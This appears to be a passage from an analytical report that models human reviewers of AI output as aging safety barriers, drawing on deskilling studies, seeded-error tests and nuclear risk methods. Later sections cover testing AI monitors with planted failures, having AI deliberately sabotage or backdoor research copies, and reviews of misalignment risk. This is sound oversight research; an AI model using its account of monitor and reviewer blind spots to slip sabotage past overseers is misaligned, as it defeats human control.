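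An institution can decline without any individual getting worse. Suppose a team of 20 reviewers misses 10% of errors. Each year two of them retire, and their replacements, who learned the job with AI, miss 30%. The team's miss probability rises to 0.20 after five years and 0.30 after ten, when the last of the original reviewers has left. On a chart, this rise would look exactly like linear aging, but retraining the original reviewers would not slow it. To forecast the decline, the organization would need its retirement and hiring plans instead of an aging factor.

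There is little data on how much new skill people are developing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage data from AI tools mostly show how people apply skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people form new skills, but not at the scale at which people now use AI.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma.

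In late 2021, four Polish centers installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. They used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

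| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Randomized trials had found that such systems raise the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points, yet these doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had previously found without it. That difference could be chance, but something other than reliance on AI may also have lowered detection on all days in the second period.

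A heavier workload might also have lowered the detection rate, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also asked whether doctors with such long experience could truly lose a skill in three months or had just changed their habits.

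The fall also varied by doctors' sex and by center. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male doctors. It fell most at the two centers where it was initially highest, as would be expected if those initial rates were high partly by chance.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the lack of a significant decline in such measures is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas across the two periods, so the study could easily have missed a change.

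In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may have redirected their skill instead of losing it. With AI flagging growths, a doctor might put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study only to generate hypotheses.

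### Trials that found no decline

Yuichi Mori, one of those researchers, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

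| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors either, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill.

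Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it is more like a habit of waiting for the AI than like wear. People who oversee AI usually keep working with it, though, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

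*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at the start improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that the study covered one center, included no beginners, and involved people who had developed the AI system. Gains from three years of ordinary experience could also have masked some loss of skill.

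*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a much larger American study, which covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that had installed AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. The increase is good for patients, but it doesn't show how the doctors would perform without AI. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide gaps in trainees' skills until they had to work without it.

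*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence on newcomers includes randomized experiments. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

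The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Twelve relied on it to write or fix their code, and averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written, and averaged 65% or more. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

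The experiment took about an hour, so it shows that people learned less with AI, not that they forgot anything. It also revealed a practical problem with testing unaided skill, because in the first two pilot studies roughly a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

Later experiments also suggest that relying on AI erodes skill, but they don't clearly separate skill from effort. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse at the end, although they had chosen to ask. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared 85 people who had AI help on a reading task with 83 who had none. After the help was removed, the AI group solved 76% of the problems, compared with 89% for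 the other group, and skipped more. Adults don't forget how to read in one session, so this looks more like lower motivation than lost skill.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that describes a similar pattern. In several studies, generative AI improved people's work while they had it but left them no better, and sometimes worse, when they lost it. Those who were no better afterwards had failed to learn, which an aging factor does not describe.

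Over longer periods, the effect seems to depend on who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those on the rosters of two major programming competitions. The study suggests that qualifying for AI-free competition selects for people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Employers could use AI-free hiring tests to avoid gradually filling a review team with people who never learned the work.

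### How fast pilots' skills fade

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much of their work for decades. In a 2016 study that the Polish researchers cite, Haslbeck and Hoermann had pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. This supports measuring a reviewer's "age" in the model as time without practice rather than years in the job.

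Relying on automation may erode mental skills more than physical ones. In a 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practiced them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. The latter is the part of flying that most resembles overseeing an AI system.

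Neither experiment followed the same pilots as they practiced less, so neither gives a rate of skill loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a regulator encouraged pilots to practice but did not measure how much they practiced.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had tested them along the way, so the study gives only an upper limit on how long forgetting takes.

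There is even less evidence on whether lost skill recovers. The Norwegian colonoscopy results are consistent with either a quick recovery or no loss at all.

### Doing the work and judging it

Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task themselves, whereas a reviewer has to judge what a machine has done. Judging is sometimes much easier. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes longer. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, calls such checks "bounded". It argues that unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments have no bounded check, so the person checking them needs the full competence to do the work. People are also most tempted to trust AI on these tasks.

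If that is right, deskilling is a small risk for reviewers who can run a reliable test on an AI system's output and a large one for reviewers who must assess an unfamiliar software design. An analyst should therefore give the two jobs different aging factors.

Evidence from programming partly supports this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people supervised coding agents through 216 tasks. Those who rated their own Python skills higher oversaw the agents more effectively, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. Practice at delegating did not seem to replace programming skill. However, the skill ratings were self-reported, and success rates varied across tasks from 8% to 75%.

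Shen and Tamkin's quiz also tested skills needed to review AI-written code. The gap between the groups was widest for debugging, or finding and explaining errors. Programmers without AI had met more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which had apparently taught them to judge code. But the gap was narrowest for reading code, a skill reviewers need just as much.

In colonoscopy, the skill of finding adenomas without AI only partly overlaps with the skill of overseeing the AI. To catch an adenoma that the AI has missed, a doctor has to search the bowel much as if there were no AI. Dismissing the AI's false alarms is a different skill, which the Polish study didn't measure.

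### An aging factor from the Polish study

The Polish study remains the best basis for a trial estimate because it measured experts at their real work before and after AI was introduced. The calculation here is only illustrative and assumes that lost skill caused the entire fall in detection.

A detection rate has to be converted into a miss probability, since many patients have no adenomas to find. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors miss 20–26% of adenomas in routine practice. Suppose that the Polish doctors missed 23% at first and found 77%. If adenomas stayed equally common, and each affected patient had just one, the share found later was

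0.77 × 22.4 / 28.4 = 0.607

The miss probability therefore rose from 0.23 to 0.393. Over three months, that is

0.163 / 0.25 = 0.65 per year

For the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who had quarterly audits, each additional lapse per year raised the miss probability by 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. To match the doctors' decline, that reviewer's aging factor would have to be

0.65 / 0.125 = 5.2 lapses per year, per year

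The invented value was 0.1. Based on the study's confidence interval, chance alone could put the new estimate anywhere from about 1.4 to 9.1. The timing is also uncertain, because the later detection rate is an average over a period when the doctors had used AI for perhaps two months. Dividing by two months instead of three would make the aging factor 50% larger.

The estimate is also absurd as a long-term forecast, because a miss probability that rose by 0.65 a year would reach 1 after 14 months. Two measurements cannot show what happens next. Each row of this table fits the two Polish detection rates without AI equally well:

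| Possible explanation | Miss probability after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill declines in a straight line | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Doctors lose 21% of their remaining skill each quarter | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Doctors changed a habit once | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Fewer patients had adenomas, and skill stayed the same | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The last explanation holds only if the share of patients with adenomas fell from 37% to 29%. Adjusting for age and sex makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the patients could have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

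*The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a forgetting rate to each of four fields, assuming that people lose a constant share of their remaining skill. The rate is 2% a week for colonoscopy but only 0.2% a month for pilots. The Polish doctors' miss probability would rise by about 0.5 in the first year at the colonoscopy rate, but by only about 0.02 at the pilots' rate, which is close to the 0.0125 in the invented example.

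Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the skills, but the inputs are not comparable. The pilots' rate is based on the 38% who failed basic awareness tasks, not on a measured decline from an earlier score. Another of the four rates is based on students whose exam scores were lower after they had studied with AI, but those students may never have learned the material in the first place.

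A better estimate needs a comparison with people who did not use AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as the difference between people's unaided decisions after repeated AI use and the decisions they would have made if they had never used it. A before-and-after study uses people's earlier decisions in place of those hypothetical decisions, which works only if their experience, cases and resources have not changed.

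*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes an experiment that would avoid this problem. An organization would give AI to its teams in random order, measure everyone's expertise beforehand, and test them at intervals with the AI removed. The teams still waiting for AI would show how much performance changed for other reasons, and the repeated tests could show whether expertise declines steadily or drops once. Assigning extra training at random would show whether making up for the lost practice prevents the decline.

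## Can a decline in oversight be detected and reversed?

A probabilistic safety assessment that models aging helps a plant only if tests reveal wear and maintenance then removes it. Tests have a fairly good record of revealing wear in equipment. Lofaro, Subudhi and colleagues (1989), in *Aging Study of Boiling Water Reactor Residual Heat Removal System*, reviewed 1,673 failures from 1974 to 1986 in a system that cools the core after a shutdown and can also inject water in an emergency. Aging caused about 70% of the failures. The table shows how staff discovered all 1,673 failures.

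| How staff found the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Routine test | 42% |
| Inspection | 23% |
| Operational abnormality, such as a valve that did not open on demand | 27% |
| Maintenance | 6% |
| Alarm | 2% |

Tests and inspections found 65% of the failures. Another 27% surfaced only when something went wrong while operators were using the system for ordinary shutdown cooling or switching it between its two functions. Routine use therefore served as an extra test, and none of these failures surfaced because emergency injection was needed and unavailable.

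These figures don't directly measure test coverage. The next scheduled test might have found some of the 27% if routine use hadn't revealed them first, and the records omit failures that nobody noticed.

Component failure rates rose by 0 to 17% a year, and in the study's model the system's unavailability rose two- to fourfold over 50 years. Lofaro and colleagues thought the effect might be so moderate partly because the system is strictly tested and mostly stands idle. Staff at these plants seem to have improved with time. Human error caused 20% of failures in the plants' early years but 7% in later years, perhaps because staff got to know their procedures better.

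### Airport screeners and forensic analysts

The closest equivalent for people is a seeded error test, which plants known errors among real cases. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the image learns immediately that it was fake.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Detection did not decline. The average hit rate was below 90% for the first two and a half years and then rose above it. Training, experience and better hiring could all explain the rise, but so could familiarity with the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them each year. The study could not distinguish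 better threat detection from recognition of familiar images.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower share than in the image tests. Their odds of catching a real item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation in their score on the false images. The images are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

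Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, looked for the reason. In about one image in six, the false item lay at an unnatural angle, which made it easier to spot. Removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out simple, uncluttered bags had a much larger effect, lowering detection by about 10 percentage points. An organization testing the people who review its AI's work should probably worry less about making seeded errors look perfect than about placing enough of them in long, messy pieces of work.

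Forensic laboratories can use invented cases to test more than an individual's eyesight. In Houston, quality staff made up criminal cases, with false names and evidence, and submitted them through the police property room. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these test cases from 2015 to 2018, all satisfactorily. They recognized 51 as tests, including 31 of the 284 drug cases. Sometimes they noticed that the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner correctly identified a test because a gun she had never examined "smelled familiar".

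The perfect score leaves out at least one lapse. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprint processing, so the laboratory added another check. The test was useful because it followed a case through the whole organization, including steps that nobody had planned to score.

### Known answers and simulators

Companies can test content moderators by mixing into their usual work some posts whose correct label a senior team has already agreed on. This takes little extra work because the posts already exist. But teams agree most easily on clear cases, so a good score is weak evidence that a moderator handles borderline posts well, and those require the most judgment.

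Federal rules require American reactor operators to complete a requalification program at least every two years and take an operating test every year. The rules also require airline captains to have a check or simulator training about every six months. A simulator can present emergencies too rare or dangerous to stage in real work. But people know they are in a simulator, so the test measures what they can do when alert and prepared.

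A pass also doesn't show how much skill someone has lost since the last session, especially if refresher training comes just before the test. To measure that loss, instructors would need to score people before any practice and again afterwards. Some airlines do the first scoring under the Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Qualification Program, in which crews fly selected maneuvers before practicing them.

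### Seeded errors in AI output

Several experiments have given people AI output with known errors in it. In a 2025 study, doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, epocrates reports.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A test that seeds errors before reviewers have come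 to trust the system may greatly overstate how well they would do a month later.

Other results are less alarming. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Because results vary this much, an organization can't use a miss probability estimated from somebody else's reviewers.

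How AI output is presented to people may matter as much as their skill. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions for which an AI model's confidence was low. Those who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer.

These experiments measured performance over a short time, so they provide miss rates but not a rate of decline. They also did not cover the people who review AI agents inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found no public test that seeded errors to see whether those reviewers caught them. Apollo had already placed failures in agents' records to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and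 OpenAI. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They point out that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results, or face sanctions. Their measure would show how well the whole system works. To learn whether the reviewers were declining, a company would also have to record which flaws reached a reviewer.

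### How many seeded errors a test needs

If a human overseer catches 29 seeded errors in a row, we can be 95% confident that their probability of missing one is below 10%. Lowering that bound to 5% at the same confidence takes 59 in a row.

Detecting a change takes many more errors. Let p₁ be the miss probability in an earlier period, p₂ the miss probability in a later one, and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at a two-sided 5% significance level, the number of seeded errors needed in each period is

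n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives

n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.05² ≈ 435

| Change in miss probability | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | about 2,320 |
| 5% to 10% | about 435 |
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 5% to 20% | about 76 |

The best reviewers are therefore the hardest to monitor.

The average screener in Buser and colleagues' study saw 345 false threats in half a year, not far short of the 435 needed in each period. A reviewer who got 20 seeded errors a quarter, as in the earlier example of a performance limit, would take more than five years to reach 435. That example's trigger, three or more misses out of 20, works well for a large decline. But if a reviewer's miss probability had doubled from 5% to 10%, it would detect the change in only 32% of quarters.

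An organization can pool its reviewers' results. In principle, 22 reviewers with 20 errors each could supply enough data in one quarter. In practice, results from the same person tend to be alike, so they carry less information than results from different people. If the correlation between one reviewer's results were 0.05, the number needed would grow by a factor of

1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

and the organization would need about 43 reviewers. It could manage with fewer by testing the same people in both periods. The pooled figure could also stay flat while some reviewers got worse and others improved.

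AI companies have a harder problem because so little of their agents' work reaches a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. If 5% of those 50 contained seeded errors, the share of casework that the Houston laboratory aims for, collecting 435 seeded errors would take more than three years. By then the company would have replaced the models under review, probably several times. Giving reviewers a separate batch of test cases would be much faster, but they would know that it was a test.

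### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Seeded errors usually resemble mistakes that someone has already seen or imagined. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains, developers build agents to handle many different situations, so nobody can list every way they might fail. Some known errors are also hard to notice. *For the record* suggests that omissions in AI-drafted medical notes may be particularly difficult because the reviewer has to realize that something is missing. A test seeded only with wrong statements would not measure how well reviewers catch omissions.

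Suppose, as an illustration, that 70% of an AI system's dangerous errors are of familiar kinds, which its reviewers miss 5% of the time. The other 30% are new kinds, which they miss half the time. The overall miss probability is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185

but a test built from familiar errors gives 0.05. A new model then makes fewer of the familiar errors, so new kinds become 60% of the total. The true miss probability rises to

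0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32

and the test still gives 0.05. The reviewers have not changed at all. In the nuclear formula, the new kinds of error belong with the failures that no test finds, so more frequent testing would not help.

Better seeded errors would help, and a capable AI system could probably invent more varied ones than a fixed library contains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes telling an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results in a controlled copy of a company's research environment. The company would report the share of attempts that its oversight caught, overall and for each type of task. The paper rates the proposal's feasibility as low to moderate because the copy has to resemble real work. An AI system told to misbehave may also do so differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

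Airports check their false images against covert tests with real objects. An AI company could similarly ask outsiders to try to get a harmless but forbidden change past its reviewers by any method they chose. If reviewers caught most of the usual seeded errors but missed most of the outsiders' changes, the company would know that its regular test had poor coverage. Even if reviewers did well on both tests, errors that neither the company nor the outsiders had imagined would remain untested.

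### What testing costs

Hundl and colleagues estimate that the Houston program needs about two full-time staff. In 2018 its toxicology section also spent $28,901 on test supplies, while most other sections spent a few hundred dollars or nothing. Analysts also spend time on the false cases. For AI oversight, test supplies would be cheap, but software has to stop a seeded action from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

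The same trigger of three misses out of 20 also produces false alarms. A careful reviewer who misses only 5% of errors has about a 27% chance of a needless investigation each year, so further testing is a more sensible first response than a penalty.

Buser and colleagues also found that measuring a screener's performance reliably takes many images. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Textbooks recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. In the last half-year, 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener had seen. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalize screeners for their scores.

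Tests that seem like traps can make staff resent the organization. Houston's laboratory made its tests partly a game by giving a coffee gift card to anyone who correctly spotted one and charging a dollar for a wrong guess. The laboratory used the analysts' explanations for their guesses to make later tests more realistic, but the prizes also made people very alert to the program. In AI oversight, that alertness could be dangerous if a reviewer mistook real sabotage for a test. Airport systems reduce a related risk by removing the false threat and having the screener examine the bag again.

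Seeding errors into the work also improves reviewers' performance. Airports put false threats into 1–4% of bags partly because people miss more of what they rarely see, and the immediate feedback may help to keep them motivated. The miss probability from a seeded error test therefore applies only while the seeding continues. If an organization tested its reviewers intensively for a month, got a good result and stopped, it could not assume that the result still held.

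### Does retraining restore performance?

The largest trial of retraining used fake phishing emails, a form of seeded error sent to a whole workforce. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with ten simulated campaigns over eight months among more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization, and found that the training had limited value (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). It reduced failures by just 1.7%, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

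But HR Dive reports that about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and that a third closed it without engaging with the material. The trial is therefore good evidence against brief training that people can skip, but much weaker evidence against intensive practice. An analyst who estimated maintenance effectiveness from a list of scheduled courses would have made the same mistake as one who trusted the cleaning records at Davis-Besse.

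Reviewers' impressions cannot replace a test of their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tried a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that judged the interface by speed or confidence would have concluded that oversight had improved.

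Practice without AI is a more direct remedy for lost skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice. Both proposals are reasonable, but nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether either one restores the performance of people who review AI output.

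Such a trial could estimate maintenance effectiveness from three tests. Let q₀ be the reviewers' miss probability when they were fresh, q₁ their miss probability just before retraining, and q₂ their miss probability afterwards. If misses rise in a straight line with effective age, the share of the decline that retraining removes is

ε = (q₁ − q₂) / (q₁ − q₀)

If the three values are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.09, then ε = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. With 400 seeded errors in each test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.94, which is too wide to distinguish a poor course from an excellent one. If 100 reviewers each received 20 errors per test, the interval would shrink to about 0.15 on either side of 0.6, or about 0.2 with the correlation assumed earlier. A large organization could therefore measure how effective its course is for a group, but not for each person.

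The calculation would mean little if the AI system had changed between tests or if the reviewers had simply learned the test. To show that maintenance effectiveness can be measured for people, a trial would need these results:

- Reviewers miss clearly more seeded errors before retraining than they did when fresh, on tests of equal difficulty.
- With retraining in random order, those who have had it improve more than those still waiting.
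- The improvement extends to kinds of error that the course did not include, and most of it remains several months later.
- A second round of retraining gives a similar value of ε.
- Reviewers with better scores also catch more of the errors that outsiders plant.

No published study of AI reviewers appears to have established even the first result over months.

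## Do more capable AI and shared weaknesses break the calculation?

Testing and retraining can at best restore reviewers' original ability. That may not be enough, because the AI systems they check keep changing. A thirty-year-old pump has to move the same amount of water as when it was new, but a reviewer may face a new model every few months, with errors that are harder to see. The simple aging model also multiplies the failure probabilities of separate barriers, which is valid only if the barriers fail independently.

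### A pipe with a thinning wall

Engineers often treat failure as a contest between load and capacity. A part fails when the load on it exceeds its capacity, the most it can bear. Both vary, so analysts give each a probability distribution:

P(failure at age t) = P(load > capacity at age t)

Wear lowers the capacity over time. But a growing load also raises the failure probability, even if the part has not worn at all.

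The NRC's *Incorporating Aging Effects into Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001) added a model of this kind to the PRA of the Surry plant in Virginia. It covered the corrosion that thins carbon steel pipes, which had ruptured an 18-inch pipe at Surry in December 1986. The pipe's capacity is the pressure that its remaining wall can hold. The load is the normal operating pressure plus occasional surges. If surges arrive at a rate of ν per year, the expected number that are strong enough to burst the pipe over T years is

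ν ∫₀ᵀ P(surge > capacity at age t) dt

and the probability that the pipe survives them all is e raised to minus that number.

For an emergency feedwater pipe in a hypothetical variant of the plant, the probability of a rupture was 0.004 in the first year, 0.035 in the eleventh and 0.02 in the fifteenth. A failure rate that rises in a straight line cannot produce the fall between years eleven and fifteen. The probability likely fell because the analysts did not know how fast the pipe would corrode. A pipe that corroded quickly would probably have burst by year eleven, so one that survives is more likely to be corroding slowly. Some of the fall may also be noise from the simulation.

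The researchers concluded that a rising failure rate alone does not fully describe aging. They also warned that a carelessly chosen curve can hide the physical cause of the failures, which makes the aging harder to manage.

The researchers' model did not account for the plants' pipe inspections, because estimating how often inspectors missed the thinning was beyond the study's scope. Its corrosion formula was also imprecise, even though the researchers could compare it with 1,049 measurements. When the formula predicted a loss of 25 micrograms per square centimeter per hour, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 52. At Surry, thinning in the main feedwater pipe raised the plant's total core damage risk by less than 0.2% over ten years.

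### Harder errors, same reviewers

For human oversight, the load is the difficulty of the errors and the capacity is the reviewer's ability to find them. Suppose, as an illustration, that both have scores on the same scale, and that a reviewer misses any error whose difficulty exceeds the reviewer's ability at that moment. Ability is 1.64 points higher than difficulty on average. Difficulty varies between errors with a standard deviation of 0.8, and ability varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of

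√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1

If both follow normal distributions, the reviewer misses 5% of errors at first. The table shows what happens if new AI models raise the average difficulty by 0.5 points a year, if the reviewer's ability falls by 0.1 points a year, or both.

| Year | Miss probability, errors get harder | Miss probability, ability falls | Miss probability, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
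| 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

If the AI system makes ten dangerous errors a year, about 2 get through over four years when nothing changes, about 3 when only the reviewer's ability falls, and about 12 when only the difficulty rises.

This reviewer has lost no ability that a refresher course could restore, but an analyst who saw only the rising miss probability might mistake it for wear and prescribe a refresher anyway. A course on the new kinds of error could help by adding ability the reviewer never had. Maintenance effectiveness cannot represent that gain, because its maximum value, 1, means "as good as new".

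An analyst who extrapolated from early results would also underestimate the later miss probability. It rises by about 0.08 in the first year, and a straight line through that rise gives 0.36 by year four instead of 0.64. In practice, difficulty would probably rise in jumps as new models arrived, making extrapolation even less reliable.

More capable AI may also make fewer errors. If the number of dangerous errors in this example halved every year while they became harder to catch, the reviewer would miss about 0.5 a year at the start, 0.65 in the second year and 0.4 by year four. By then the AI would be making a sixteenth as many dangerous errors, but the number the reviewer missed would have fallen by only about a fifth.

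*Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes a similar idea, the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes oversight capacity, such as expertise, staff and monitoring tools, from the oversight an organization achieves, because a company may decide not to use all its capacity. It considers only how the need for oversight changes, not how large that need is. A risk calculation would require both, and the size of the need is getting harder to estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review by the evaluation group METR, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

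### Low risk because the load is light

A company can have a good safety record because its safeguards are strong or because nothing has tested them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later makes the case for the company's safeguards. It lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

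Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

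If they are right, an analyst cannot infer a low miss probability from the absence of disasters. The risk could also rise with the next model even if every reviewer and monitor worked as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review, suggests that the margin may be shrinking. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

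### How success changes with the capability gap

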